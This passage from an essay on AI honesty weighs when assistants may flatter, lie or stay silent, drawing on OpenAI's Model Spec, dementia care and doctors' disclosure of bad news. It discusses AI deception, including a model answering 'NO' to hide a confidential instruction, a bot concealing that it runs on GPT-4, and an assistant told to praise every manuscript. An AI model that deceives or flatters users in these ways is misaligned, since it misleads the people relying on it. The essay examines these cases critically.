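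Isaac thinks robots that lie in these ways will seem more like us, which will help people work with them. That could equally be a reason for caution, since people may trust such a robot as they would a colleague without knowing whose interests it serves. Bridewell replies that nobody has to believe what a robot says, because hearers weigh the source and the content. But the users in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't seem very good at spotting a biased assistant.

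A machine would also need to know when a white lie is welcome. Bridewell says that a deceptive robot must be able to represent what other people believe and want. *TactfulToM* (2025) tested language models on their understanding of white lies and found that they fell well short of people and relied mostly on pattern matching. Newer models may do better, but even an assistant that understood white lies perfectly wouldn't know about a resignation that the novelist hadn't mentioned.

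### When refusing to play along is a message

A strict rule can backfire if the assistant applies it to social conventions. Someone who types "How are you?" and receives a paragraph about whether language models have feelings will probably take it as a snub. Even people who want a tougher rule than OpenAI's tend to allow such conventions. One proposal, quoted on the blog thezvi, would forbid falsehoods "no matter what" but exempt "statements generally understood to be pleasantries". The blogger objects that such a default would get in the way of fiction.

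*Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots* argues that some deception by chatbots may be justified, and that whether it is should depend on the local culture. In a culture where a host is expected to insist three times when offering something, an assistant that refuses to exaggerate may sound colder than its developers intended.

A rule against lying is harder to apply to silence than to greetings. If an assistant praises good poems and says nothing about bad ones, a writer who hears nothing can infer that it thought the poem was bad. An assistant that never lies can't hide its low opinion by claiming to like the poem, as a friend could.

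OpenAI recognises, in a very different setting, that refusing to answer can reveal the answer. In one of its examples, the model has a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". When a user asks whether its instructions include that word, the model declines to answer. This reveals nothing, because it would have declined whatever the word was. The user then asks whether it recognises the text "Never use the word". Refusing now would confirm the guess, because the model would have had no reason to refuse if the guess had been wrong. OpenAI therefore wants it to play dumb, and to answer "NO" if the user insists on a yes or no.

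OpenAI openly calls that answer a lie and says such cases are extremely unlikely in normal use. Still, it allows its models to lie to protect a secret but not to protect a user's feelings. The best defence of this difference is probably that someone probing for a secret is trying to outwit the system, while the novelist is relying on it.

The first refusal suggests a way to be tactful without lying. An assistant could make a habit of not volunteering verdicts on poems that people share for fun, whether the poems are good or bad, so that its silence reveals nothing. It would have to do this consistently, because if it praised one poem unprompted, the user could take its silence about the next as criticism. The habit also stops working once the user asks "Is it good?"

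### What people think of lying machines

People don't object to every lie that a machine tells. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, had 498 people each read one of three stories:

- A care robot tells Maria, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon, although he died about three years ago.
- A cleaning robot in a rented holiday home secretly films a guest.
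- A robot in a shop complains of feeling sore while it helps to carry a couch, although it can't feel anything. A worried colleague tells it to stop and finds someone else to help.

Participants generally approved of the lie to Maria. They disapproved most of the secret filming and considered it the most deceptive, and many blamed people other than the robot for it. They rated the fake soreness about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, but did not generally approve of it.

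Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the results may reflect the details of each story rather than the kind of deception. Maria can't retain the truth or use it, and hearing it again might only bring back her grief. People also tend to accept lies from other people in such cases. The novelist can use the truth, so approval of the lie to Maria doesn't imply approval of false praise.

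The robot's fake soreness is closer to something assistants might do every day. "I was moved by your second chapter" claims that the assistant had a feeling, and may persuade the novelist more than "The second chapter is good." If people dislike a robot's invented backache, they may also dislike an assistant's invented enthusiasm once they notice it. An assistant can avoid the problem by describing the chapter instead of its reaction.

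### How much stricter should the rule be?

A friend who blurts out "Lovely!" can be excused for having had no time to think. An assistant can draft a reply and discard it before the user sees it, so it can nearly always find something to say that is both kind and true. A ban on false reassurance therefore does less harm to an assistant's users than it would to a person's friends. It seems reasonable to apply the ban to assistants even when the user is someone who writes as a hobby, but to exempt routine pleasantries such as "How are you?"

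Excess praise needs a different remedy, because no rule about single replies can set how many compliments a haiku deserves. A developer could give the assistant a hundred haiku that readers have already ranked and check whether its praise falls as the poems get worse. If it still calls the worst ten "evocative", it is too flattering, even if nobody can point to a false sentence.

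## Should the rule change with the context or the relationship?

An assistant that never gives false reassurance can still choose whether to sound like an examiner or a friend, and whether to mention every fault it notices or only the worst one. People often adjust both, and some also adjust how truthful they are. There are three main views on how far an assistant should do the same.

The first is that it should treat everyone alike. The second is that truthfulness should stay fixed while tone and volunteered detail vary. The third is that all its norms, including truthfulness, should depend on its role. Here is how each view might handle "Is it good?" when the novelist's chapters are weak:

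| The assistant's role | One rule everywhere | Fixed truthfulness | Norms that follow the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript reviewer | "Not yet", with every fault | "Not yet", with every fault | "Not yet", with every fault |
| Tutor of a nervous beginner | "Not yet", with every fault | "Not yet", with the one fault to fix next | Perhaps "You're doing really well" |
| Companion | "Not yet", with every fault | "Not yet", said warmly, with the faults if the user wants them | Perhaps "I love it" |

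### Three views

Treating everyone alike is easy to check and hard to abuse. Users can learn what the assistant means by "not bad", and a company can't excuse flattery by calling its product a friend. It also seems fair. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a score out of five for Mike's proof of Pythagoras's theorem, then for Maria's identical one. The assistant must give both a 5, and neither users nor developers can override this. But the example covers only the score, and Mike and Maria may still need different explanations.

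The view works poorly for a man who shows the assistant the eulogy he will read at his father's funeral in the morning and asks if it's all right. The eulogy contains some clichés, and the second story wanders. A magazine editor would want to hear about both problems, but the man mostly needs to know whether anything will go wrong when he reads it aloud.

Under fixed truthfulness, the assistant can say that the eulogy will work without mentioning the clichés. Cheng and colleagues found that friendly wording did little harm, which gives this view some support. OpenAI's 2025 rules are close to it. Warmth and formality are "guidelines", which context alone can change, but the rules against lying and sycophancy are stricter. For example, the assistant should normally sound like a colleague, but it may answer "yooooooooo" with "Yo! What's up?"

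A rule never to lie is hardest to defend when the true answer can only hurt. Suppose a woman whose father died last week asks whether he would have lived if she had called an ambulance an hour sooner. The answer is probably yes, but many kind people would tell her no.

The third view draws on how people already judge one another. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes four functions that relationships can serve: care (helping without expecting anything back), transaction (fair exchange), hierarchy (coordinating people with unequal authority) and mating. In each type of relationship, people expect some of these functions and discourage others. In the paper's example, a lonely user says they have nobody to talk to, and a chatbot replies that it can't discuss their personal life. That looks like a serious fault in a mental health app,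 but it could be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. In an American sample, such expectations about relationships predicted people's moral judgements better than family ties or social closeness did.

Earp and colleagues present their model as a description of what people expect, and say it doesn't show which expectations are right. The model therefore doesn't establish that a companion may flatter people even if a reviewer may not. Earp and colleagues also mention truthfulness, along with politeness and turn-taking, as a norm for human-AI interaction in general.

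The third view has the most trouble with an assistant that fills several roles at once. As a companion, it tells the novelist that it loves the book, and an hour later it helps draft the resignation letter. A novelist with a fond friend and a blunt careers adviser knows which of them to ask about the job, but here both opinions come from the same assistant.

### How doctors break bad news

Medicine shows that a role's norms can be mistaken. In 1961, Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979, Dennis Novack and colleagues reported that 97% of the doctors who answered similar questions at another American hospital preferred to tell patients. An assistant that copied the doctor's role in 1961 would have learned to hide the diagnosis.

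Many doctors now learn a protocol called SPIKES, which Walter Baile and colleagues published in 2000. It has six steps:

1. Setting: find somewhere private and allow enough time.
2. Perception: ask what the patient already understands.
3. Invitation: ask how much the patient wants to know.
4. Knowledge: warn that bad news is coming, then give it in plain words and small pieces.
5. Emotions: acknowledge how the patient feels.
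6. Strategy and summary: discuss what happens next.

None of these steps requires the doctor to say anything false. The third also lets patients limit what they hear. A patient who says "Just tell me about the treatment" has chosen not to know the odds, and the doctor can respect that without pretending the odds are good.

Training in how to break bad news makes doctors more confident, and observers rate them as better at it, but it is much less clear that their patients end up less distressed. Carola Seifart and colleagues (2014) asked 350 German cancer patients how they had been told bad news, and only 46% were completely satisfied. That shows room for improvement, but it doesn't measure how well SPIKES works when doctors follow it.

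An assistant could borrow the invitation step by asking, "Do you want a verdict, or ideas for the next draft?" If it asks only after reading weak chapters, the novelist may guess the verdict from the question. Doctors can avoid this by asking when they order a test, before anybody knows the result. An assistant could likewise ask when the novelist first mentions the chapters.

### Lies in dementia care

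Carers sometimes tell a person with dementia that a dead husband is at work, or that the bus home is coming soon. Some call these "therapeutic lies". In a British survey by Ian James and colleagues, published in 2006, nearly all the care-home staff who responded said they lied to residents.

The main defence is that the truth would hurt the person without helping, as with the care robot that lied to Maria. Critics reply that awareness comes and goes, so the person may catch the lie and stop trusting the carer. Lies can also become a quick way of keeping residents quiet. And there is often an alternative. A woman who asks for her husband may be frightened or lonely, and a carer can say "Tell me about him" without claiming that he is on his way.

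Anna Day and colleagues (2011) interviewed 14 people with dementia. Most thought lying to someone with dementia could be acceptable if it was in that person's interests, and that it mattered whether the person would notice. An inquiry by Britain's Mental Health Foundation (2016) recommended starting as close to the truth as possible and treating outright lies as a last resort.

These arguments depend on someone knowing the person well. A family and a care team can learn what upsets the person and change their approach if a lie makes things worse. A general assistant sees only that a user has asked the same question four times, which could mean dementia, tiredness or a bad internet connection. An exception may be justified for a device that a care team sets up and supervises, but not for an assistant that lies to users based on its own diagnosis.

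### First drafts and final deadlines

Stacey Finkelstein and Ayelet Fishbach (2012) found that students in a beginners' French class were more interested in a teacher who would praise their strengths, while advanced students were more interested in one who would point out their mistakes. The researchers suggest that beginners use feedback to decide whether to continue, and experts use it to judge how much they still have to learn.

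There is reason to give a beginner fewer corrections, but not to call a bad story good, because a teacher can praise its real strengths. The same applies to someone with very little time. Suppose a user's grant application is due tomorrow, and it lacks the budget page, has several typos and rests on a weak idea. The user can fix the first two problems tonight but can't rebuild the project.

The assistant could start with "Here is what you can fix tonight". This makes it clear that the list is partial, so leaving out the weak idea is less likely to mislead the user. But if the user asks "Will it get funded?" or could wait for a later round, the assistant should mention the weak idea. A deadline is a good reason to omit a fault that nobody can fix in time, but not one that is merely awkward to mention.

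### Fresh grief

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user's father died last year and the user thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. In the rejected reply, the assistant says that if the friends seem tired of it, "they probably are". That may be true, but the assistant has never met them. In the approved reply, the assistant sympathises, suggests a support group or a journal, and offers to listen. It gives no opinion about the friends, which is reasonable because the user hasn't asked for one.

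The woman who asks about the ambulance has raised the subject herself. Usually the assistant can honestly say that it doesn't know, since it hasn't seen her father's medical records, and that she could act only on what she knew then. If the facts point to yes, it can ask whether she wants to go through them now or another time. If she still wants an answer, it should give her one as gently as it can.

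That answer may hurt her more than a friend's lie would, and an assistant that is truthful in every context has to accept that hurt. One reason to accept it is that the assistant can't be sure the truth is useless to her. Her mother may have the same heart condition, and if the woman believes that an hour makes no difference, she might wait next time.

### "Be brutal" and "just listen"

A user who shares draft chapters and says "Be brutal" is asking for a different tone and probably a different amount of detail, but not a lower opinion of the work. If the chapters are middling, calling them "unpublishable garbage" is as false as calling them "wonderful." A developer could test for this by having the assistant mark the same chapters out of ten twice, once when asked to be gentle and once when asked to be brutal. The wording should change a lot, but the mark should stay nearly the same.

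A user who only wants to be heard hasn't asked for a verdict, so withholding one needn't mislead them. It is harder to decide what to say when they seem to have overlooked something serious. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user is "SO OVER" their job and wants a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow. In the approved reply, the assistant recalls that the user once said they were saving for a home, and suggests some options to consider first.

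In contrast, OpenAI rejects a reply that asks a delighted future law student whether they feel ready for the work. Both users are making a big change, but quitting tomorrow conflicts with one user's stated goal, while the student has given no sign of overlooking anything.

The reply about the resignation could do more of what the user asked for by providing the letter with a sentence about the house above it. OpenAI wants the assistant to raise such a conflict briefly and then respect the user's decision.

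### When both sides know it's pretend

The novelist might ask the assistant to play a publisher who adores the book, for fun or to practise accepting an offer. "We'll print a million copies!" is then part of the role-play. OpenAI treats invented statistics for a satirical article the same way, because a user who asks for them has no "reasonable expectation of truth".

This exception depends on what the user understands, which can change during a conversation. If the novelist stops and asks "But seriously, is it good?", the assistant should stop playing the enthusiastic publisher and give its own assessment. If it can't tell whether the question is part of the role-play, it should ask.

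Earp and colleagues distinguish people who believe that an AI system cares about them from people who knowingly act as though it does, in a kind of immersive fiction. Longer games are harder to judge because someone may drift from one state to the other over several months, and their messages may look much the same throughout.

### Companions

Many young people could now drift in this way. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so a lack of friends probably isn't why most of these users choose AI.

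Survey respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey can't show whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI makes people lonelier, or whether something else explains both. It also didn't measure whether the companions flattered users.

Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that make AI companions. If a companion keeps reminding users that it is software run by a company, they may feel hurt that their friend doesn't really care. If it rarely reminds them, they may trust it more than they should. Under the fixed-truthfulness view, a companion doesn't have to give constant reminders, but it can't say "I missed you today" when it didn't, unless the user clearly understands this as fiction.

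OpenAI sets firmer limits on the assistant's relationships with users than on lying. Under its 2025 rules, the assistant may not engage in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human contact, and nobody can override this. It may tell a lonely user "I'm here if you'd like to talk", but not that talking to them "makes me so happy". If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the assistant should be sympathetic and suggest that the user tell their friends how they feel.

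These rules may make the assistant too reticent when a user who isn't sure they still like their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI rejects a confident yes, which is fair because the assistant knows almost nothing about him. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things began to change. That is a good start, but if the user then says he reads their messages and hides their keys, the assistant should tell them that this is a bad sign. Ryu and colleagues found that some people take an assistant's silence as approval.

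Old friends can often be franker with each other than strangers can, but only some of the reasons, such as memory, apply to an assistant. An assistant that has read five of a novelist's drafts can point out that the dialogue has the same fault it had last spring. The novelist also learns how to interpret the assistant's praise, at least until the company changes the assistant. Earp and colleagues mention the companion app Replika, which distressed some users when it stopped returning their sexual advances after an update.

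The shared risk that makes a friend's frankness a sign that they care doesn't carry over to an assistant. A friend can also protect the novelist's face by giving up some of their own ("My first novel was dreadful too"). The assistant has never written a first novel, so it can't honestly say this. But the novelist may have more to lose as the relationship goes on, because they have told the assistant about their hopes, marriage and debts.

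In a long relationship, an assistant has reason to be more specific and to choose more carefully when to raise a painful subject, but not to make its assessment more or less favorable.

### Who may change the rule?

The user and the company deploying the assistant may want different rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, either can override the ban on lying with an explicit instruction, and the company's instructions take priority over the user's. In one example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that secret. When a user asks about it directly, OpenAI approves the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

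By the same logic, a firm that sells self-publishing packages could tell its assistant to call every manuscript ready to print. OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies. But the assistant might still obey, so the novelist would have to rely on OpenAI to notice and punish the firm.

Earp and colleagues compare a company's role to that of parents who hire a nanny. The parents limit what the nanny may do, but they also care about the child for the child's own sake. A company may have no such concern for its users.

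Another of OpenAI's examples suggests a better limit on companies, which is that they can restrict what the assistant says if it tells users about the restriction. A developer tells the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI would count giving the kilometres without explanation as misleading. A company could restrict opinions in the same way. If a grammar checker says "I can't judge the story here, only the grammar", the novelist knows to ask someone else, but would have less reason to ask if it called the story wonderful.

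OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops much of the detailed guidance on style. It adds a section on using conversations and memories to understand what people want, and a default of following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. Users can still explicitly override rules at the "user" level, where the 2025 version had put its rules on lying and sycophancy.

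Some rules also depend on who the user is. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for people aged 13 to 17, because their developmental needs differ from those of adults. Those differences are a good reason to take more care when commenting on a 14-year-old's first story, but a 14-year-old can tell as easily as an adult when an assistant praises everything.

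### Can a user agree in advance to flattery?

Suppose the novelist writes in the settings, "Always tell me my writing is wonderful." The instruction is about their own work, so refusing it would be rather paternalistic. At first, the praise probably doesn't deceive them either, because they know it is automatic and not evidence of the chapters' quality.

Problems arise when users forget the instruction they gave or their plans change. Someone who wrote on Sundays in January may, by June, be thinking of leaving their job, while the assistant still follows the instruction from January.

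Earp and colleagues suggest a different kind of advance consent, in which competent users could choose to let an AI system override them in certain circumstances, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. His crew were right to ignore him when he begged for release, because the song had clouded his judgement. Nothing similar clouds the judgement of a novelist who asks "But is it actually good?" They want information that their earlier instruction rules out, so the assistant should treat the question as cancelling that instruction.

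The comparison with Ulysses works better for a promise of honesty. A user could write, "Tell me the truth about my work, even if I beg you for a compliment." If the user was having a bad night, the assistant could keep that promise and still comfort them.

Researchers have a practice that comes closer to agreed deception. Franklin Miller and colleagues argued in 2005 that researchers who have to mislead volunteers should tell them beforehand that they will be misled about something, and explain afterwards what it was. The volunteers agree to a limited deception with a definite end. An assistant asked for flattery could set similar limits by following the instruction for one conversation only, and dropping it whenever the user sincerely asks for an assessment or mentions a decision that depends on the work.

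An assistant shouldn't assume the user has given this consent, for example by flattering a novelist just because they sound fragile. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new Model Spec, OpenAI wants the model to consider what a user might want on reflection, but not to treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

### Adapting to culture without guessing

An assistant can adapt its manner to a culture without changing what it tells people. Russian speakers soften disagreement less than English speakers do, so an assistant reviewing a story might leave out an apology in Russian that it would include in English, but it would still say in both languages that the dialogue is wooden. OpenAI's 2025 rules for ChatGPT make a similar distinction. Apart from legal requirements, adapting ChatGPT to a place or a person may change only the guidelines, such as those on warmth and formality,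 and not the stricter rules on honesty.

The assistant risks guessing someone's culture from poor evidence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask what cuisines or ingredients they like rather than suggest dishes based on the outfit.

Even a correct guess about someone's background is a poor guide to how much truth they want. In a survey published in 1995, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 older people in Los Angeles whether a patient whose cancer had spread should learn the diagnosis. Among European Americans, 87% said yes, compared with 47% of Korean Americans. Despite this large difference, a doctor who kept the diagnosis from every Korean American patient would still have gone against the views of nearly half of them.

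The same is true of subtler preferences. A novelist writing in Japanese may have spent ten years in a New York newsroom and find indirect criticism maddening. The assistant can start a little more gently because of the language, then ask how direct the novelist wants it to be.
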